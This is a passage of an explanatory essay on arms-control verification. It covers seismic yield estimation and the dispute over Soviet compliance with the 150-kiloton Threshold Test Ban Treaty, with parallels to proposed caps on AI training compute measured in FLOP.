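# Why verifying a numerical cap demands more than verifying a ban

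## Detecting an event and estimating its size

Verification, in arms control, is the process by which the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. It matters because a state benefits from such an agreement mainly through the other side's restraint. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, wrote that each country usually starts from the cautious working hypothesis that the others would cheat if they felt sure enough of escaping notice. Two congressional intelligence committees and a foreign affairs committee had asked the OTA how well seismology could verify limits on Soviet nuclear tests.

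The kind of rule determines what a verifier has to look for. A ban forbids an activity at any size. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a ban because, as the US National Academies note, it prohibits all nuclear explosions. A cap permits an activity up to a stated number and forbids it above that. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, is a cap despite its name, because it allowed underground weapon tests of up to 150 kilotons. A reporting threshold is milder than either, since activity above the number stays lawful but triggers legal duties. The European Union's AI Act has such a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the requirements the Act places on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

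### Three tasks

OTA split the monitoring of underground tests into separate tasks. Detection means recognising that something has shaken the ground and locating it. Identification means deciding whether the source was a nuclear explosion. Estimation means working out the explosion's yield, the energy it released, in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. OTA put the Hiroshima bomb at 13 kilotons, so a test at the 1974 limit would be more than eleven times as large.

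All three tasks start from the same signal. An underground nuclear explosion releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second, creating a bubble of vaporised rock at about a million degrees. A shock wave spreads from the bubble and crushes the surrounding rock. The shock weakens with distance until it only squeezes the rock, which springs back after a few oscillations. Beyond that point, the disturbance travels as seismic waves like those from earthquakes. Some of these waves pass through the body of the Earth and others travel along its surface, and instruments more than 2,000 kilometres away can record both.

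Detecting a small explosion at such distances depends largely on whether its signal stands out from the background noise, which is the slight shaking of the ground caused by wind, ocean waves and even rush-hour traffic. By the 1980s this was no great obstacle. OTA reproduced a recording, made in Norway, of a quarter-kiloton Soviet test 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times as strong as the noise.

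Analysts distinguish explosions from earthquakes by how the source moved. An explosion pushes on the surrounding rock in every direction and produces mainly compressional waves, in which the rock shakes back and forth along the line of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of the crust slip past each other and produce mostly shear waves, in which the rock shakes from side to side. Analysts often do not need to compare the waves, because more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep for a nuclear test or in an implausible place for one. The difficult cases were small events, and the most difficult were chemical explosions in mines and quarries, which push on the rock just as a nuclear explosion does.

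Estimation takes an event that the analyst has already identified and asks how big it was. The seismologist measures the size of a particular wave on the record and corrects it for distance and for conditions at the station, which gives a magnitude. Turning the magnitude into kilotons then takes a formula, and the formula has to come from explosions whose yields somebody already knows. NORSAR, in *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, gives a common version:

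magnitude = 0.75 log(yield) + k

The yield is in kilotons, the logarithm is to base 10, and k is a constant for each test site that depends partly on its geology. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological observatory, identified that North Korean test as a nuclear explosion in its first notice, but later more than doubled its estimate of the yield. The notice, *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, gave a magnitude of 5.8 and a yield of 120 kilotons. NORSAR later settled on a magnitude of 6.1 and a yield of 250 kilotons. The seismologist Thorne Lay and his colleagues also estimated about 250 kilotons. *2017 North Korean nuclear test was order of magnitude larger* (2019), from UC Santa Cruz, placed that figure at the high end of the earlier ranges.

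The revision doesn't matter for a ban, because North Korea had set off a nuclear explosion, and 120 kilotons would break a ban as surely as 250. But if a 150-kiloton cap had applied to North Korea (none did), raising the magnitude estimate by 0.3 units would have changed the finding from compliance to violation.

The second figure is also uncertain. NORSAR had no reliable reference yields for the North Korean site, so it used a k of 4.3, which others had recommended for a Russian test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. With a k of 4.5, the same magnitude of 6.1 gives a yield of about 136 kilotons, which is below the cap again. A verifier can therefore be certain that a nuclear explosion took place without knowing whether it exceeded a cap.

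Verifying a cap requires estimating an event's size, in addition to the detection and identification that a ban requires. A reporting threshold also requires estimation, because someone has to establish whom the duties apply to. At 150 kilotons, nearly all the difficulty lay in estimating yield. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a 1988 conference paper from Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty observatory, called detection and identification easy at that level and yield estimation "remarkably contentious".

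### Lawful events that look unlawful

Having to estimate an event's size changes what counts as evidence of a violation. Under a ban on nuclear tests, one confirmed test is enough. Confirming it can take a lot of work, since a quarry blast can resemble a small nuclear test, but other kinds of evidence, such as radioactive gas in the air or a visit to the site, can resolve doubt about what the event was. Under a cap, a test is a violation only if its size exceeds the limit, and every measurement of size has some error. Better instruments reduce that error but can't eliminate it.

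A state that wants the largest lawful explosion will test right at the limit. Some estimates of a 150-kiloton test will be a little high and others a little low. OTA pointed out that if the method has no systematic bias, about half of them will be above 150 kilotons. A state that has complied with the treaty will therefore appear, about half the time, to have violated it.

How far a lawful test's estimated yield may exceed the limit depends on the quality of the method. Seismologists express this quality as a factor of uncertainty. Multiplying and dividing an estimate by the factor gives the range that contains the true value 95 times in 100, so with a factor of 2, an estimate of 150 kilotons gives a range of 75 to 300. OTA considered a case in which the Soviet Union fired 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, and the Americans measured them with a factor of 2. It calculated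 a 92 percent chance that at least one estimate would be 225 kilotons or more, which is 50 percent above the limit.

OTA compared the problem to a radar speed check. Police do not ticket a driver clocked at 58.7 miles per hour in a 55 zone, because speedometers are not that accurate and curves and other factors introduce small errors into the radar reading. Above 65, they no longer doubt that the driver was speeding. A reading of 160 kilotons under a 150-kiloton cap corresponds to 58.7 miles per hour, and by the same standard only a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would show that a violation had probably occurred. A ban is more like a road closed to traffic, where an officer only needs a clear view of a car to establish a violation.

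As the comparison with police radar shows, a cap comes to have two numbers, the limit in the text and a higher one at which the verifier is prepared to accuse. But police radar is much more accurate than the seismic methods of the time, which had an uncertainty of a factor of 2. On OTA's figures, that uncertainty means that half of all readings of a 150-kiloton test fall between 118 and 191 kilotons, and roughly one in four is higher. A verifier who made an accusation at 190 kilotons would therefore wrongly accuse a party testing at the limit about once in every four tests. With a factor of 1.3, 95 readings in 100 fall between 115 and 195 kilotons, and only about one in forty is higher. A threshold near 190 kilotons is therefore reasonable only with the more accurate method, at least if the verifier judges each test by itself. As a result, an argument about whether a state was cheating could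 quickly become one about measuring equipment.

Uncertainty in the estimates does not give a would-be cheat a safe margin above the cap, because he cannot know in advance whether an estimate will be too high or too low. OTA stressed that a test of 180 or 190 kilotons might just as easily be measured at well over 200 as pass for a lawful one.

### From kilotons to operations

Proposals to limit AI development have the same structure, but the quantity to be measured is the amount of arithmetic rather than explosive energy. A current AI model is a very large network of simple units. The strengths of the connections between these units, called weights, determine what the model does. In a training run, a computer feeds the model enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by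 more than 100 experts, the first stage of training uses the most computation, taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The size of a training run is its training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines as the number of computational operations used in training. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's capacity is the rate at which it can compute, measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because their abbreviations are so similar and because people also use "compute" loosely for the rate and for the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) observes that a rule can use either unit. A limit in FLOP/s restricts how much computing power someone may assemble,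 while a limit in FLOP restricts how much computation they may do with it.

A data centre that sustains 10^20 operations per second performs 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, 10^26 in under twelve days, and more than 7 × 10^26 in ninety days. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP per training run, the same data centre could be well within the law or far outside it, depending on how long a run lasted and what share of the chips it used. Neither can be determined from the size of the building.

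Training compute is harder to measure than the yield of a nuclear test, though both are amounts. An explosion releases its energy all at once, and its signal grows with the yield. The National Academies put the seismic waves from a 150-kiloton test at about 50 times the height of those from a one-kiloton test. A training run is spread over weeks, and its visible sign is a facility whose size reflects how fast it can compute. To find the total, someone has to count, for instance by adding up a data centre's declared uses and comparing the sum with everything it could have computed, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests.

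Caps of this kind have so far only been proposed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, sets two thresholds for training, both measured in FLOP. It prohibits training above the "strict" threshold, which is therefore a cap. The "monitored" threshold is closer to a reporting threshold, because training above it is subject to supervision by an international authority. A verifier would need to estimate operations for both.

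Outsiders have already misjudged the size of training runs whose existence was public. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The models were on sale and known to be the products of large training runs, but laboratories usually keep the number of operations secret for competitive reasons. Without that number, outsiders could not reliably tell whether the models were above or below a threshold that legislators were already using.

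### More information, or more effort

The claim that a cap "demands more" than a ban can mean that the verifier needs to know the size of each event, as well as whether it happened and what kind it was. It can also mean that verification takes more effort overall, with more stations or inspectors, more money, and more intrusion into the other side's affairs. People confuse the two meanings without noticing, though the evidence for each is quite different.

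The claim that verifying a cap takes more information than verifying a ban is nearly true by definition, since nobody can apply a numerical limit without measuring something. The substantive questions are how accurate the measurement has to be and whether a verifier can make it from a distance.

It is not yet established that verifying a cap takes more effort than verifying a ban, and there are reasons to doubt it. OTA judged that the United States could readily monitor tests above 10 kilotons with stations outside the Soviet Union. Below one or two kilotons, it expected monitoring to be much harder, because small explosions are easier to muffle and there are more earthquakes and quarry blasts to confuse them with. A total ban has no lower limit, so its verifier has to look for these small events, while the verifier of a high cap can ignore them. Koopmanschap and Barten find a similar pattern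 for AI, where hidden computing sites become harder to detect as the permitted amount of computing falls. A high cap might therefore take less effort to verify than a ban, even though every event near the limit needs measuring.

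## The 150-kiloton limit measured from abroad, 1974–1987

In March 1974 the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed in principle to forbid nuclear explosions above a certain size, but did not settle the limit. In May an American delegation flew to Moscow for what Washington called technical discussions. *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, by Edward Ifft, deputy to the chief American negotiator, reports that the delegation planned to stay a few days but stayed five weeks. The two delegations completed the treaty except for the limit, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev set at 150 kilotons at their summit in July.

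### Where the number came from

Accounts of the bargaining differ. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because he had learned overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger would accept nothing lower.

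The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev heard another version. His *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) quotes his 1984 diary notes of a conversation with Kissinger's former deputy William Hyland. According to Hyland, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and Gromyko settled on 200, and Nixon then asked for 150. Brezhnev agreed, but Gromyko kept arguing for 200 until the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down and listen. Timerbaev was not in the room and did not vouch for the story. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit, Kissinger reports that the American side had proposed 150 kilotons and a single threshold, which fits the last step of both versions.

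The 150-kiloton limit came out of an argument about how much testing the military would give up, not out of seismology, since officials thought that stations outside the testing country could readily monitor a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 appealed to the Americans because it did little to restrict their weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage. The United States could no longer hold large tests in Nevada because they damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya.

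The negotiators could have chosen a different kind of cap. In June 1974 the US Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission suggested a limit of seismic magnitude 5.8 and a quota of five tests a year (*DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban*, 1974). The Soviet ministries wanted separate quotas for different yields: one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. Timerbaev writes that his delegation dropped this plan partly because it would have needed complex and strict monitoring, which Moscow would not accept. Under it, verifiers would have had to judge explosions against several yield thresholds instead of one.

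The treaty relied on "national technical means" for verification, the diplomatic term for monitoring equipment that a state operates without the other side's help. In practice this meant seismology, because instruments in other countries can record the seismic waves from a test. Chemists can measure a yield to within about 10 percent from the radioactive products of an explosion, but they need access to the test site, and their analysis may expose the weapon's design. Timing the shock wave in the nearby rock also requires access.

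The negotiators knew that seismologists would need additional data to estimate yields. Under a protocol to the treaty, each side was to describe the geology of its testing areas and give the yield, date, depth and position of two past explosions in every geologically distinct area. These yields were to be as close to 150 kilotons as possible. Designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a new device will be, so the two governments also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

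The two sides were to exchange data when they ratified the treaty, but neither ratified it for sixteen years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* notes that in 1976 each government separately announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime. The cap therefore took effect without the information its negotiators had considered necessary for checking it, a result Ifft calls bizarre.

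### From magnitude to kilotons

The magnitudes in this dispute came mainly from the P wave, the compressional wave that arrives first. The seismologist divides the largest swing of the ground in its first few seconds by the time that one oscillation lasts, takes the logarithm, corrects for distance, and averages the results from many stations. OTA gives the general form of the equation that connects the magnitude to the yield:

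M = A + B log Y + bias correction

M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A is the magnitude that a one-kiloton explosion would have at the reference site, where the formula was worked out, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. B is the slope, or the rise in magnitude when the yield grows tenfold. The bias correction allows for differences between the reference site and the test site, where the same explosion may send out stronger or weaker waves. NORSAR's equation for North Korea has the same form, with B set at 0.75 and the constant k replacing both A and the correction.

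The United States derived A and B from tests whose yields it knew, its own in Nevada and some French ones in the Sahara. It kept A and B secret, so any public worked example has to assume a slope. The examples below use NORSAR's 0.75 and, for comparison, a steeper 0.9.

Because the scale is logarithmic, an error in magnitude multiplies the estimated yield instead of adding to it. If the magnitude is wrong by d, the estimated yield is wrong by a factor of 10 raised to the power d/B. With a slope B of 0.75, an error of a tenth of a magnitude unit changes the yield by about 36 percent. A shallower slope makes the error in yield larger.

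### Hot rock under Nevada

Nevada was a poor standard. The movement of the North American and Pacific plates is still deforming the region, and the upper mantle beneath it, the layer below the Earth's crust, is unusually hot and possibly partly molten. Hot rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, stable ground, and the cold, solid rock underneath transmits the waves strongly. A bomb exploded there produces a larger signal at distant stations than the same bomb in Nevada. An analyst who used the Nevada formula without correction would therefore overestimate the size of the Soviet explosion.

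The Americans had met this problem on their own territory. In 1965 they exploded Longshot on an Alaskan island and announced its yield as 80 kilotons. When seismologists applied the Nevada formula to its P-wave magnitude, they got 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the announced yield. That error equals about 0.43 magnitude units with a magnitude-yield slope of 0.75, or about 0.52 with a slope of 0.9. Longshot could not supply the correction for Soviet tests, because a single test carries some random error and a result from Alaska might not apply to Kazakhstan. But it showed that the Nevada formula could be wrong by a factor of more than three at another site.

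The Americans had no explosion of known yield in Kazakhstan, so they had to infer the correction. One way was to compare P waves with surface waves, which mostly miss the hot zone below. Explosions that produce equal surface waves have P-wave magnitudes 0.3 to 0.4 units lower in Nevada than in Kazakhstan, as expected if the mantle under Nevada absorbs more of the P waves. Measurements of heat flow, electrical conductivity and the speed of seismic waves also pointed to hot rock under the western United States. OTA granted that most of the evidence was indirect. Explosions can also release strain stored in the rock, which distorts the surface waves, though seismologists can detect this and allow for it.

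A correction of 0.35, in the middle of that range, has a large effect on the estimated yield. The table gives the average estimate an analyst would obtain for a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons if the true bias were 0.35.

| Correction applied | Estimate, slope 0.75 | Estimate, slope 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 439 kilotons | 367 kilotons |
| Half (0.175) | 257 kilotons | 235 kilotons |
| Full (0.35) | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

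A proposed limit stated as a magnitude would have been easier to check, because seismologists measure magnitude and would not have had to convert it into kilotons. But by the same arithmetic, setting the same magnitude limit for both countries would have allowed explosions in Nevada about two and a half to three times as powerful as those in Kazakhstan.

### Half a correction

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the American monitoring network, reported Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons when the two countries began observing the limit in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested.

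Van der Vink and Paine attribute the choice of a small correction to caution. It made the Americans unlikely to accept an illegal Soviet test as lawful, but more likely to mistake a lawful test for a violation. As the middle row of the table shows, with half the correction, a typical test at the limit would appear to exceed it by more than 50 percent.

Critics of the treaty saw the same decision as a political favour to Moscow. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, claims that the Carter White House ordered the intelligence agencies to adopt a method that halved the yield estimates, to bring Soviet tests under the limit. But the evidence about the mantle suggests that the correction was too small. British seismologists, who compensated more fully for the geology, were getting lower yields for the same Soviet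 tests. Ifft writes that the "yield wars" between the British and the Americans went on for years before the Americans accepted that the British estimates were more accurate.

Scientific panels repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the American government increased it several times over the following decade. From 1981 to 1990 the executive branch still repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. In his March 1987 report to Congress, President Reagan described "a number of tests" as "likely" violations.

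The data promised in the protocol could have narrowed the disagreement, but the treaty remained unratified. Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a total ban and thought a vote on it would be a waste of effort. The Reagan administration held that the treaty could not be adequately verified as it stood. Several senators agreed that nobody could measure Soviet tests with enough confidence, so the United States still did not ratify the treaty, even though ratification would have improved the measurements. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after they had begun observing the limit.

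The Heritage Foundation pointed out that the Soviet Union could supply false yields for its two calibration explosions in the data exchange, and that the treaty provided no way to check them. OTA disagreed with the Foundation about most things, but it reported that many experts doubted the value of the data for the same reason. If the Soviets understated the yields of their past tests and the Americans believed them, the Americans would also underestimate every later test at the site.

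### What a factor of two allows

American officials put the uncertainty of their seismic estimates at a factor of two, or 75 to 300 kilotons for a test at the 150-kiloton limit. The estimates form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the range extends 75 kilotons below the limit and 150 above it. Nearly all public argument over compliance was about what this factor meant.

In January 1987 Robert Barker, an assistant to the secretary of defense, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, with 95 percent probability, have an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons or as low as 75. These were the usual uncertainty figures, but OTA found the statement misleading because it gave the impression that the Soviets could test at twice the limit and almost certainly get a reading within it. A 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less only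 if the estimate were too low by at least a factor of two. Five estimates in 100 are off by that much, and half of those are too high, so the chance is 2.5 percent, or one in 40. The chance that two such tests would both be measured at 150 or less is one in 1,600, and for three it is one in 64,000.

The curve also shows that a state obeying the limit can appear to break it. A single test at 150 kilotons has about an 88 percent chance of reading below 225, so the chance that twenty such tests all read below 225 is 0.88 to the power of twenty, or about 8 percent. That leaves the 92 percent chance OTA gives for at least one alarming reading among twenty lawful tests.

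The one-in-40 figure, however, understates a cheat's chance of escaping accusation. A reading above 150 kilotons could still be low enough to avoid one, and OTA acknowledged that any reading within the normal error of a 150-kiloton test might be. How often a cheat escapes depends on how high a reading the verifier will accept without making an accusation. The following figures come from the same curve.

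| Reading at which the verifier accuses | Chance that one 300-kiloton test escapes | Chance of at least one false accusation in 20 tests at 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 150 | 2.5 percent | Nearly certain |
| 225 or more | 20 percent | 92 percent |
| 300 or more | 50 percent | About 40 percent |

None of these lines would be satisfactory for judging tests one at a time, because the yield estimates were uncertain by a factor of two. Even a verifier who waited for a reading of twice the limit would wrongly accuse a lawful state in about two out of five such series and miss half of the tests that really were at twice the limit.

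The more extreme odds are also somewhat doubtful. OTA warned that the bell curve fits real measurements reasonably well near the middle but almost certainly not at the ends. Nobody had the data to distinguish a one-in-64,000 chance from a one-in-5,000 chance.

### Error that a cheat can use

The figure of one in 1,600 comes from multiplying two chances, which is correct only if the two measurement errors are independent, as random errors are. With random errors, each further illegal test lowers the chance that all of them will look lawful and raises the chance that at least one will look flagrant. A 300-kiloton test has one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or more.

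An error in the bias correction is systematic and shifts the yield estimate for every test at the site in the same direction. If the Americans had subtracted a tenth of a magnitude unit too much, then with a magnitude-yield slope of 0.9 they would have underestimated each Soviet yield by a factor of about 1.3. The Soviets could then have tested at 190 kilotons year after year while the estimates clustered around 150.

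OTA's figure of one in 1,600 for the chance that two tests would both escape detection assumes that their errors were independent. But OTA also wrote that most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests near 150 kilotons was systematic, because nobody had calibrated the site, and that analysts had inflated the random error to cover it. To the extent that the factor of two reflected uncertainty about systematic error, the errors in the two tests were not independent, and the chance that both would escape detection was closer to one in 40 than to one in 1,600.

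A state can exploit a systematic error, however, only if the verifier is unknowingly underestimating yields and the state knows or guesses this. The American constants were secret. The Soviets knew their own yields and could have learned something from American complaints, but from the protests of the 1970s they would have learned that the Americans were overestimating. The half correction made lawful tests look illegal and gave the Soviets nothing to exploit.

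Unlike random error, systematic error can also be corrected if the verifier can measure a few explosions of known yield at the site. The verifier can then calculate the bias and subtract it from the estimates for every other test there, including past ones. The remaining error is mostly random, so a state planning to cheat cannot rely on it to hide a violation, though it may make an honest state's test appear to exceed the limit.

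### The pattern of Soviet tests

Random error shrinks when an analyst averages many tests, because high and low readings offset each other. If the error is wholly random, a factor-of-two uncertainty for a single reading falls to a factor of 2 raised to the power of one over the square root of twenty, or about 1.17, for the geometric average of twenty readings. Twenty tests at 150 kilotons should then average between about 128 and 175 kilotons, and twenty at 300 should average between about 257 and 350. A verifier could easily tell the two series apart, even without being able to tell a single 300-kiloton test from a single lawful one, provided that the estimate of bias was right.

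Seismologists who examined the whole Soviet record found it consistent with the treaty. OTA counted about ten Soviet tests, out of more than 200 since 1974, with central estimates above 150 kilotons if the analyst used a correction below 0.35. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. All the Soviet estimates fell within the scatter expected, at 90 percent confidence, from tests of 150 kilotons or less. Statisticians at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also concluded that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons, and Milo Nordyke, the laboratory's head of treaty verification, told the Senate this in February 1987. The laboratory designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious motive to excuse Soviet violations.

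Lynn Sykes of Columbia University had served on the American delegation in 1974. He and his colleagues later calculated yields for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. Using P waves alone and a correction of 0.35, they obtained yields from 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging about 153. Adding surface waves where available lowered the average to about 150. That the largest yields stopped so close to the legal limit suggests the Soviet Union was observing it.

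The pattern showed that Soviet tests had a ceiling, but the estimated yield at that ceiling depends on the correction for geology. Halving the correction, with a slope of 0.9, raises the P-wave average for the same six explosions to about 240 kilotons. The seismologists had the stronger case on this point, because several independent kinds of evidence supported a correction near 0.35, while the smaller correction had begun as a deliberate margin of safety. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the incorrect claims of Soviet cheating on the failure to account for the geology.

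Supporters of the charge had another argument, which did not depend on the bias. Waves from explosions at the same site follow the same path, so an analyst can compare the explosions' sizes without knowing their absolute yields. The Heritage Foundation observed that the large Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those from 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones were at about 300 kilotons. The later tests could be lawful only if the Soviet Union had spent more than two years testing at about half the limit or less, which the Foundation found incredible in a government that habitually pressed agreements to their limits.

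The comparison is sound, and OTA accepted that yields had risen, but it cannot establish the starting point. OTA noted that the Soviets had followed a similar pattern in Kazakhstan in the two years before the treaty, when no limit applied, and that they might have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. It also noted that in July 1987 Soviet negotiators invited American scientists to measure explosions at the test site. A government hiding a decade of violations had good reason not to make that offer, because the resulting calibration would apply to old recordings as well as new ones.

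### Could have cheated, or did

The Heritage Foundation, which supported the administration, also argued that the Soviet Union would hardly have deployed its new intercontinental missiles, with warheads in the megaton range, unless it had tested well above 150 kilotons. But the treaty's limit did not take effect until April 1976, and Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976. Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, told the Senate that American designers had used the interval before the limit took effect to collect the data they needed for the MX and Trident II warheads, and that his laboratory normally assumed the Soviets had done the same.

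Barker, speaking for the Defense Department, warned that the Soviets could now benefit militarily from a secret test at 300 to 450 kilotons, because most of their intercontinental missiles carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, much smaller than those of 1974. Under the existing arrangements, he said, the Americans could not deny the Soviets such tests, "at least occasionally". The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered the same possibility and accepted it. They reasoned that the monitors would notice a sustained programme of illegal tests, and that a single undetected test would give the Soviets less of an advantage than the treaty denied them.

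Both were partly right about the arithmetic. A verifier whose yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, and who alleges a violation only when an estimate exceeds 225 kilotons, misses a single 300-kiloton test one time in five. If the errors are random from one test to the next, he misses five such tests in a row about once in 2,900 times. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a paper for a 1988 colloquium of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, estimated that developing a new weapon took five to ten tests on average. Not all of them would have to exceed the limit, so the odds of missing every violation in a real programme lie somewhere between those two figures. Better seismology could not determine how much military value one or two illegal tests would have.

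Even if Barker's argument is correct, it shows only that the Soviet Union could have cheated, whereas the charge before Congress was that it probably had. In June 1988 members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked William Burns, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, for the reasoning behind the charge. He replied that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, that the United States could not yet do so, and that this was why it called violations likely. Van der Vink and Paine object that he treated uncertainty as evidence of guilt. By the same reasoning, the United States would also have been a likely violator, since analysts using the same method estimated that its own tests exceeded the limit about as often.

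Both critics had been involved in the dispute. Gregory van der Vink had directed the OTA study, and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. They believed that officials had prolonged the dispute to delay a total ban on testing. Their objection to Burns's logic holds even if they were wrong about that.

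Some opponents of the charge also overstated their case. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* called the charge "demonstrably false", based on the statistical studies that OTA had cited. Those studies make a programme of large violations very unlikely, but they cannot rule out a single test at 170 kilotons. In 1990 the administration of George H. W. Bush dropped the word "likely" and wrote that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. Long after the Soviet Union collapsed, Ifft wrote that he knew of nothing that settled whether it had exceeded 150 kilotons, by accident or on purpose. He was also unsure how often the United States had done so.

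### How accurate is accurate enough

In 1974 the American government considered a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates adequate for verifying the treaty. Officials quoted that uncertainty at 90 percent confidence. They later switched to 95 percent, which statisticians found more convenient, but kept the factor of two, making the standard stricter. OTA put the original standard at a factor of about 2.5 at 95 percent confidence, although its own table of confidence ranges implies closer to 2.3.

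By 1987 the administration considered verification adequate only if it could measure yields to within a factor of 1.3. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, reflected this stricter standard when it described remote seismic methods as too inaccurate for effective verification. Most seismologists believed they could already measure the yields of Soviet tests to within a factor of about 1.5 by combining several types of wave.

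There were reasonable arguments for a stricter standard. One was Barker's point about smaller warheads, since an overrun that would have been trivial in 1974 might matter when missiles carried less powerful weapons. A factor of 1.3 also makes false accusations much rarer. But these arguments support a tighter figure in general, not 1.3 specifically.

OTA noted that a factor of 1.3 was the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, the American technique for timing the crushing of a cable buried near the bomb, which the administration was proposing to use at the Soviet test site. It reported that many people believed officials had chosen the standard to match the equipment. OTA thought they should first assess the harm that an undetected violation could do, then determine the accuracy needed to deter it. On that approach, the accuracy needed also depends on the size of the cap. With an uncertainty of a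 factor of two, the 95 percent range is 150 kilotons wide for an explosion at a 100-kiloton limit but only 1.5 kilotons wide at a one-kiloton limit, where a state has much less to gain by hiding a violation within that range.

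## Measuring the shock wave at the test site, 1983–1988

In a secret directive of February 1983, President Reagan accepted a plan to verify Soviet yields by "direct on-site measurement" and ordered officials to prepare for talks on that basis (White House, *Negotiation of Improved Nuclear Test Verification Measures*, 1983). On 14 March 1986 he announced that he had sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a technical description of CORRTEX, the technique he had in mind, and had invited Soviet scientists to Nevada that April to examine the system and monitor an American test (Reagan Library, 1986). He said he would move towards ratifying the 1974 treaty if the two governments could agree on a verification system that used such a method. The Soviet Union declined the visit, according to a British minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1986). Formal negotiations began in November 1987.

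CORRTEX, a hydrodynamic method, estimates yield from the speed of the shock wave in the rock close to the explosion. Both countries already used such methods on their own tests. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976, a companion agreement on blasts for purposes such as excavation, allowed these methods for groups of explosions with a planned total yield above 150 kilotons. Reagan wanted to use them routinely on Soviet weapon tests.

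### A few milliseconds near the bomb

*Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb 1988) divides an underground explosion into three phases. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, had also written the analysis behind OTA's account of the method, so the paper and that account are not independent sources on technical points.

The first phase of an underground nuclear explosion creates a bubble of vaporised rock. In the next, which physicists call the hydrodynamic phase, the shock wave is so powerful that the rock's strength hardly matters and the rock behaves like a fluid. The last phase produces the seismic waves, which carry less than 5 percent of the energy and are all that a seismologist abroad has to work with. The hydrodynamic method uses the shock wave during the middle phase, which for a 150-kiloton bomb means within about 25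 metres of the bomb and three milliseconds of its detonation.

To record the shock, a crew drills a second shaft, called a satellite hole, about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. For a test near 150 kilotons, the bomb lies about 650 metres down, and the satellite hole must be slightly deeper. The crew lowers an electrical cable into the satellite hole. The cable must survive the weaker disturbances that arrive first, but the shock front must be able to crush it, because crushing short-circuits the cable at that point.

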